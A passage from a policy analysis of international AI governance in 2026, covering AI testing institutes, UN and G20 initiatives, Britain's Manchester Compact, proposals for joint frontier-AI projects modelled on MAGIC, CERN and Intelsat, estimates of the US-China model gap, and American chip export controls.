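The summits' most useful product may be the institutes that test models. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first at Bletchley after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him how quickly AI was advancing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Other countries copied it, and in November 2024 ten founding members started a network of such institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation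 and Science, and DSIT, then Britain's technology department, announced that Britain would coordinate it.

The network develops shared ways of testing AI. It cannot stop a release or make a company hand over a model, and China is not a member. Pairs of allies have gone further. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement under which the British and Australian institutes share information about what frontier models can do and may exchange staff. Britain and Canada renewed a similar partnership in October. They plan to develop compatible security standards and to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026).

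This cooperation is real, but it is easiest among countries that already trust each other with secrets. The declarations China has signed commit it to much less.

### The United Nations and its competitors

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise evidence without telling governments what to do. It resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues described. The Dialogue gives all member states a place to discuss rules, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI or can make binding rules. Even so, the United States was one of two countries that voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, while 117 voted for it.

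The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered AI safety and loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The Security Council held a briefing on AI that month. Unlike the panel, the Council can impose legal obligations on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them.

Finland and Norway launched a more ambitious initiative on the day the brief came out. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene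 states when AI reached certain levels of capability.

The original list of leaders behind the call covers 20 countries, not the 22 that news reports often cite. It has 22 leaders, but two are Finnish and one heads the European Commission. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and doesn't specify the capabilities that would trigger a meeting.

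Its sponsors have tried to leave the institution's form open. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but he does not want anyone to reject the idea just because the UN would run it. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, hopes the G7 and G20 will take it up because they are smaller and more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

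China says the UN should lead, but it has also set up its own World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, a year before its founding, when China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan calling for shared infrastructure, common standards and help for poorer countries. WAICO appeals to countries that worry less about superintelligence than about having no AI of their own. The Finnish-Norwegian call acknowledges that concern by asking for wider access to expertise and trusted testing, but it offers no money or chips.

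The United States has used the G20 to promote lighter rules. At a meeting in North Carolina a few weeks before the Finnish-Norwegian call, all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles". These ask governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Leaders are due to adopt them formally in Miami in December. Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye therefore backed both the Carolina Principles and the Finnish-Norwegian call to explore a new international institution within the same month. The two texts might be compatible if the Principles apply only to national regulators, but Washington could cite the Principles against almost any proposal for an AI agency.

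Turobov (2025) is more hopeful about the G20. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or rivalry. He concludes that the G20 has kept cooperation on AI separate from its members' other disputes. The documents are weak evidence for this, because diplomats who need unanimous approval leave out whatever their governments disagree about. During those years, the United States imposed broad controls on chip sales to China. It also did not attend the November 2025 meeting in Johannesburg that produced the G20's next declaration on AI, and did not sign the declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

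Having several forums can help, because a country that belongs to more than one can carry proposals between them. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates, for example, signed both the Finnish-Norwegian call and a declaration of the American-led Pax Silica. But having several forums does harm when each great power can satisfy its partners by supporting only the one whose rules suit it.

### The Manchester Compact

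Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, wants the Manchester Compact to bring these efforts together in the G20, which holds its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The G20's members are 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, which produce 85 per cent of the world's output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Both great powers are members, as are Japan and South Korea. The Netherlands is represented through the European Union, and Taiwan is not a member.

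Burnham's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups settled principles that each country then applied at home, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). But by then banks had failed, every government was losing money and Washington wanted help. Governments have not suffered comparable losses from AI, and Trump opposes global rules.

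Burnham set out the plan on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. He cited a letter in which AISI said it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. AISI also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026). The compact's four safeguards are human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. Openness includes reporting incidents quickly, and public benefit includes keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

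These are aims, and governments could agree to them without changing anything. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* suggests a good test for the reporting safeguard, which is whether a rule specifies who must receive a report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens to a company that fails to report. Downing Street's text specifies none of these. AISI has promised to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and those details will show whether Britain has settled these points.

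Politico found considerable doubt among people familiar with the plan, according to the Greek site enikos.gr's account of its report. Burnham's team was still working on the four principles over the weekend before he presented them. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed much more work. A Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

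Some officials described a two-stage plan. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards, many already under discussion, that companies could largely police themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. The first stage fits the Carolina Principles because it needs no new regulator. The safeguard on independent experts is important at this stage because companies would be checking their own compliance.

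The timetable is a more serious problem. Burnham told MPs that waiting until November 2027 to agree safeguards would be too late. But officials expect no separate session on AI in Miami, where the war in Ukraine will dominate. G20 leaders' negotiators usually settle a summit's goals at meetings between December and March. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, said that fully developed standards would take years.

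Britain could shorten the wait by persuading companies to adopt the standards before governments endorse them. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon came to Buckingham Palace on 4 December to launch the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. But the principles are not meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), and companies have made voluntary promises at summits since the Seoul summit.

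### What middle powers could withhold

Middle powers could instead try to speed up coordination. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that a middle power gets leverage from its national strengths and its alliances. The table lists the main strengths and what limits each one.

| Lever | Who holds it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | The Netherlands, Japan | Chips and machines already delivered keep working, and ASML relies on American components |
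| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Seoul depends on American military protection, and the American company Micron also makes memory |
| Customers | The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and others | A boycott would deny their own companies the best AI |
| Sites and energy for data centres | The United Arab Emirates, the Nordic countries | Developers can build elsewhere, including at home |
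| Scientists | The United Kingdom, Canada, France | Governments cannot easily stop them from moving to California |

Machines are the strongest of these levers because nobody else can replace ASML's, but withholding them takes effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped selling them, chipmakers would have trouble expanding but could keep producing. Washington could retaliate by withholding components, including the light source that ASML makes in San Diego. The Dutch would also lose much of the income from their most valuable industry. The country prefers to sell the machines, and The National reports that a proposed American measure to restrict China's access to chips is already meeting opposition there.

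In 2025, Amadori and colleagues at ControlAI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI company, made the fullest case for using such levers. Their paper, "Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development", argues that a race to superintelligence leaves middle powers badly off whether it ends in loss of control, a war between the great powers or victory for one of them. They call siding with a great power the "Vassal's Wager", because the smaller state has to trust the winner to respect its independence afterwards.

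Their follow-up paper, "How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence", proposes a binding agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to non-members and imports of AI services from them. A state that pursued increasingly dangerous research would face penalties rising to sanctions and full economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. As more countries joined, staying out would do more economic harm, until even the great powers had reason to sign. The PoliticsHome opinion article "Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI" also calls for a middle power to go first.

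The hardest part is getting a coalition started. Suppose that each country gives up 10 units of value by joining, that success is worth 30 to every country, whether or not it joins, and that the coalition has a 60 per cent chance of success if everyone joins. Each country then gives up 10 for an expected gain of 18. But if one country's withdrawal lowers the chance by only 5 points, that country loses 1.5 in expected gains and saves 10, so it does better to leave and rely on the others. If every country reasons this way, the coalition collapses.

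Restricting trade with outsiders can solve this. A country would stay if leaving would lose it more than 8.5 in trade with the members. However, this works only once the coalition has enough members to make their trade valuable, and the first few to join would bear the full burden with little chance of success. Middle powers are then in an assurance game of their own, so they too would need an agreement that took effect only after enough of them had ratified it.

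### Depending on the states they want to restrain

Washington has more ways to hurt middle powers than they have to hurt it, and it has already used some of them. In 2026 it temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's model Fable. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that this caused "a major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI. In September, according to an Armenian news site, the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* notes that Anthropic had reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI.

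AISI may be the most respected testing body in the world, but British law doesn't entitle it to see a model. A law that made testing a condition of selling AI in Britain would help, but Britain is a small market, so companies might release their models there late or not at all. A joint rule covering Britain, Canada and the European Union would be much harder to avoid. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in April that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). So far the four countries have shared research and discussed standards, but have not jointly threatened to keep any product off their markets.

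British officials also worry that signing formal agreements now could alienate the White House. This may explain why Britain did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call, and why Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States during the same week at the UN. This caution keeps Washington talking to London, but it also limits how much pressure Britain can put on the United States.

Middle powers have more to offer as mediators. The United States and China may find it easier to accept a test or reporting form designed by a third country than one proposed by the other. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" because of its relations with both countries and the European Union. He was less confident in November, when he was asked whether Britain could bring Washington and Beijing together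 on supervising AI and said it "feels challenging" (Hornung, 2026, *Burnham*).

Beijing has reason to doubt Britain's neutrality, since Britain shares intelligence on AI with Washington and belongs to Pax Silica. Singapore may be a better mediator. It has signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, belongs to both Pax Silica and the network of institutes, and is considering joining WAICO. But Singapore can mediate only while each power lets it deal with the other, and Washington has already begun asking countries to choose between them.

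## The case for building frontier AI jointly

Even if a mediator helped the United States and China agree on standards, each would keep building AI separately. Supporters of joint development want the most dangerous systems to come from one shared project. Its members would have no rival to compete with, so they could stop for months when a test went badly.

Their argument depends partly on what governments want from AI. Countries can copy a cure or a scientific discovery at almost no cost, so every member of a project can have all of its results. Take the two equal states in the earlier game, where winning is worth 100, mutual restraint is worth 50 and a disaster costs each state 400. If a shared project gave both states the full 100 but had a probability j of causing a disaster, each would expect:

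100(1 − j) − 400j = 100 − 500j

A joint project is better than restraint if its risk of disaster, j, is below 10 per cent, and better than a race with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if j is below 23.5 per cent. But a government that mainly wants dominance over its rival would value the project at much less than 100.

### Four designs

The most demanding design is a closed laboratory with a monopoly on frontier AI development. The investor Ian Hogarth, who called his version an "island", urged AI companies to collaborate instead of competing, according to Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives a fuller plan, in which MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models above a set limit. They suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. MAGIC's researchers would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4,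 OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and redesign them so that people could understand and limit their behavior. They would build more capable systems only after proving the redesigned ones safe. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for such designs, and they do not address whether governments would agree to the plan.

A research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN would let countries share equipment that none could afford alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for Europe to pool its AI resources in this way. *CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that competing in large general-purpose models costs too much for any single European government or company. Such a centre is easier to start because it doesn't require anyone else to stop developing frontier AI, but this also means that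 every existing competitor can continue, and the centre may become another.

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought prefer the example of Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Their *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) makes the historical case. MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns it into a detailed proposal, which he describes as tentative.

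Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed that a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies develop AI to defend people against "rogue" systems that nobody controls. Governments would provide most of the money, and an umbrella organisation would set safety standards and could pool computing power. Its rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI to pursue military or economic dominance.

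| | MAGIC | CERN-style centre | Intelsat-style project | Bengio's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All states that accept the ban, perhaps led by the United States and China | European states, possibly with partners such as Canada | Nine founders led by the United States, with others free to buy in | A group of democracies |
| Ownership | Member states collectively | A public consortium, in the current European plan | Governments and companies, with 52 per cent for the United States | Independent non-profits |
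| Voting | Not settled | CFG advises against requiring consensus | By share, with larger majorities for major decisions | An umbrella body sets common rules |
| Location | One neutral site, for example in Singapore | Shared public computing centres | Half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding countries | Several countries |
| Security | Secret work on machines cut off from the internet | Open science, with protection for sensitive work | Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights | Secrets shared only inside the network |
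| Private companies | Barred from frontier work but free to build specialised AI | Partners that keep their own projects | Contractors and non-voting shareholders, barred from separate frontier training | Free to continue, under regulation |

### How Intelsat worked

The United States could have built a satellite system alone. But MacAskill and Hadshar write that it was behind the Soviet Union in the space race and wanted a quick success that would win over poorer countries. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that served mainly rich ones. European governments considered a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They joined to get satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to technical information and a say in how the system was run.

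Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, which negotiators initially estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, including those to Hawaii, which helped give the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. A limit on votes for new members guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without its consent.

Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 per cent of the vote from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so Washington needed some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Washington could then go ahead with the votes of those three countries, even if all of Europe objected. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

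To get these favourable terms quickly, the United States promised to renegotiate them later. The new agreements took effect in 1973 and capped its share of the votes at 40 per cent, however much it used the system, so it could no longer win a vote alone. COMSAT, the private company that Congress had created to run the American side, also had to hand over management of the system by 1979. American negotiators had expected to lose influence as other countries caught up, and accepted this because they cared most about the early choices, especially which type of satellite to use.

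### What carries over to AI

Intelsat shows that a dominant state will sometimes share control of a valuable technology if it gets most of the votes. It also shows that a small group can move fast. The allies signed the first agreement two years after Congress created COMSAT, partly because Washington kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where it expected Soviet delays and demands for equal votes. America's partners have more leverage today, since American AI developers cannot yet replace what TSMC and ASML supply.

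MacAskill would start with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop frontier training outside the project, with an initial limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that obeyed the limit would receive 10 per cent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

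The United States would decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders. The founders' agreement matters because companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and those votes lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, giving it a two-thirds majority by itself. The draft treaty attached to MacAskill's proposal requires only two thirds of the votes, so America's partners should insist on adding the founders' agreement.

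The allies should also be wary of postponing the final terms. Europe's bargaining position improved between 1964 and 1973 because its technology was catching up. MacAskill's treaty would leave the final terms open until five years after the arrival of AGI, or until 2045 if that came sooner. By then, the United States might have AI that could replace its allies' scientists and chip factories, leaving them little to bargain with.

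### With China or without it

Intelsat provides almost no evidence about cooperation between rivals, because the Soviet Union was not a founder and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent. It was an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international ownership, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

Of the four designs, only MAGIC might have both the United States and China among its leaders. MacAskill assumes that Washington would refuse to have China as a founder, but he would encourage it to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. China would still get a poor deal. Even if it bought all the available shares (23 per cent), it could not block a major decision alone, and it would have to stop its own frontier training. If China stayed outside and obeyed the limit, it would get cheap access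 to some models, a small share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, but it would give up its best means of enforcing that promise.

A project that excludes China would unite AI development within one bloc but would not end the race with China. It would improve on Pax Silica by ending competition among its members' own companies, which would let them use their lead for caution. MacAskill also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it is decisively ahead and can slow down later. Chinese leaders would probably see this as the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM's supporters expect states to sabotage.

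Including China would remove that danger, but each government would want a veto, and each would have to let the other's scientists learn from the project. If the project then collapsed, both countries would be better at building frontier AI than when they started.

### Control, spies and secrets

A project with a monopoly on superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Bengio proposes guarding against this by having several laboratories with roughly equal AI capabilities. If one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others would have systems capable enough to resist.

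MacAskill argues that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become authoritarian, because its members fear one another and will demand checks. The checks he proposes include a switch that lets the leaders of any founding country shut down the data centres, and encrypted weights that nobody can unlock unless two thirds of the founders agree. These would make it harder for one government to take control. But half of the computing power would be in the United States, and a government willing to seize it might also disable the switches. Encryption protects the weights best in storage, because a model needs them in usable form to run.

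Having more laboratories makes theft more likely. If spies have a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights from any one site in a given year, independently of the others, they have a 26 per cent chance of stealing them from at least one of six laboratories that share everything. A network therefore protects less well against theft than a single site does, though it protects better against a corrupt director.

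Hausenloy and colleagues propose cutting MAGIC off from the internet, dividing its scientists into separate groups and threatening leakers with prison. They point out that the American military kept the Manhattan Project secret although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The military kept the secret from the public, but Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design, and MAGIC would have to protect its secrets from rival governments.

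Rivals may also keep their best work to themselves. Armed forces built their own classified satellites outside Intelsat, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to learn from that work. Governments would have stronger reasons to withhold their AI work, because AI has more military uses. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries could join the ban and share the benefits while only a few took part in the most sensitive research. A small state might accept this, since it could not build frontier AI anyway. China would not accept being excluded from that research, and Washington would be reluctant to include it.

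### Companies and slow decisions

Companies would lose their most valuable business under MAGIC. MacAskill's plan would hurt them less because the project would hire one or more companies to do the work and pay for larger training runs than they could afford. Companies without a contract would still have to give up frontier training. Congress eased a similar problem in 1962 by setting aside half of COMSAT's shares for communications companies. But the satellite business barely existed then, and today's AI companies already have customers and investors.

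A shared project might also be slow, since its members would have to agree before it could act. Delay does little harm to a true monopoly, because nobody can overtake it, and could even be useful when members disagree about whether a model is safe. But it seriously handicaps a project that has competitors, and any project without China would have them. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, written about plans for a European laboratory, advises governments not to make decisions by consensus.

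### Europe's joint laboratory

European governments have taken up the CERN version of the idea. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that a consortium of states will own a non-profit company that hires researchers and chooses projects. Other states may join the consortium.

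EFAI's first phase has more than €1 billion in resources. Private partners, including the American chip designer AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The seven governments also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, which is equivalent to running about 11,400 chips day and night. If all of them were H100s working at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, they would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. At that rate, EFAI would need about three years to reach MacAskill's limit for a single training run.

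EFAI therefore cannot catch the leading companies by training larger versions of their models. It will look for different approaches, such as models that predict how a physical scene will change after an action. Its founders have promised open science but have not yet decided the terms for publishing its results and models. A MAGIC-style laboratory would keep such work secret.

The European project has already been slow. CFG expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026, but governments did not launch it until December, and the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The project is also meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese companies, and its sponsors are not trying to end the competition with them. Closing the launch conference, French president Emmanuel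 Macron said of Europe's AI effort that "we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

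## How large the American lead is and whether it can be held

American companies lead frontier AI development, with Chinese companies trying to catch up and Europe trying to enter the field. The size of the American lead affects which strategy makes sense. A long lead would give a bloc time for safety work. If the lead is only a few months, Washington would give up less by bargaining with Beijing over limits. If automated research could make even a small lead decisive, the cases for deterrence and for a treaty would both be stronger.

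The United States leads by months in models but, according to Bessent, by "many years" in chips. Much of the dispute is about which lead will matter more.

### The gap between models

Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag varying between four and 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score. It had put this lag at three months the previous October. People often treat the lag between open and closed models as the gap between the two countries because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed.

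These lags measure the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The follower may need longer than that to reach the leader's current level. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes about seven months. OpenAI itself took eight and a half months to go from GPT-5, which scores 150, to GPT-5.5, which scores 158.

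The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported a wider gap in May. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests in five fields, including cyber operations and mathematics, and scored it with a method that examiners use to compare students. If θ is a model's capability and δ is the difficulty of a task, the model solves the task with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

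On CAISI's scale, a model solves half the tasks whose difficulty equals its capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, largely because it chose different tests. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's answers may leak into the training data. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the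 gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

CAISI's figure is more convincing than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI has an obvious interest in finding the United States ahead. It committed to its tests in advance, ran DeepSeek's model on suitable hardware, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check the set-up. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) later found a smaller gap for another Chinese model. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model six months older, and in cyber tasks it matched one four months older.

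In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that open-weight models lagged closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, the two Chinese models matched models released four and five months before them. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI warned against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results, and said they were not a prediction of whether open models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

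The argument resumed that month, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) noted that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score.

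British and American testers then evaluated Kimi K3 on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a 32-step simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser component, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. Axios and the testers could both be right, since a model can be excellent at web design and mediocre at breaking into computers. But a government worried about a first strike should pay more attention to the cyber results.

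Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that by October GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in cyber tasks, trailed by six to seven months. Open models were also about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. A few estimates are lower. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with an American model from 3.4 months earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Most of the careful measurements from 2026 fall between four and eight months, with no clear trend.

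### What a few months are worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose capability is measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the longest task a model can complete. The table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks would be than the follower's.

| Lag | If task length doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
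| 4 months (open-weight models, May 2026) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7 months (average Chinese lag since 2023) | 3.4 | 2 |
| 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 4 | 2.2 |
| 14 months (widest Chinese lag since 2023) | 11 | 4 |

With a four-month lead, the American model might do a job that takes a person two days, while the Chinese model could do one that takes a day. That twofold gap would be a real commercial advantage. It is hard to see how it alone would decide a war, though an elevenfold gap would be more alarming.

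All these measurements use models that outsiders can test, and the most capable systems may not be among them. Suppose an American company tests each new model privately for five months before release, while its Chinese rival does so for one month. A four-month gap between their releases would mean an eight-month gap in development. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, so comparisons of public models may increasingly understate the American lead. They could also miss a secret Chinese project. Published scores therefore give Beijing and Washington only a rough idea of who would be ahead in a crisis.

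### Four years of chip controls

Chip controls are the main American policy for keeping the lead. The US government has tightened them repeatedly since October 2022, usually after companies found a way around the previous rule, and has relaxed them twice.

| Date | American action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, and the tools to make advanced chips | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections |
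| October 2023 | Based the limit on processing power, which covered both of those chips, and extended it to about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Samsung lost most of its Chinese market for this memory |
| April to July 2025 | Required licences for the H20, then agreed to grant them | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
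| December 2025 to January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power | Washington approved many sales, but few chips arrived |
| November 2026 | Restricted the use of overseas data centres by Chinese companies | Beijing threatened countermeasures |

The November rule deals with renting advanced chips abroad, which had been legal for years. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider sent nothing to the customer.

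A US rule now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media. It also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule.

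The limit still leaves a useful amount of computing. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about that much to train Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese model of January 2026. The rule would do more to stop a Chinese company from renting the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a much larger model.

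Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers, and on a government whose departments disagree. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation. Two days earlier, Bessent had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for months of delay in restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and gave Chinese companies access to them. *Bessent says Commerce Department responsible for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* reports that Megaspeed was also accused of smuggling chips into China, and that the company said there was no evidence of this.

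Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000.

### The H200 and weak demand

American officials have approved the sale of far more chips than the low end of CNAS's range for smuggling. By May 2026, they had allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of 3.4 million requested, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon says have links to the Chinese military. At the efficiency assumed above, that many H200s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks.

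Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

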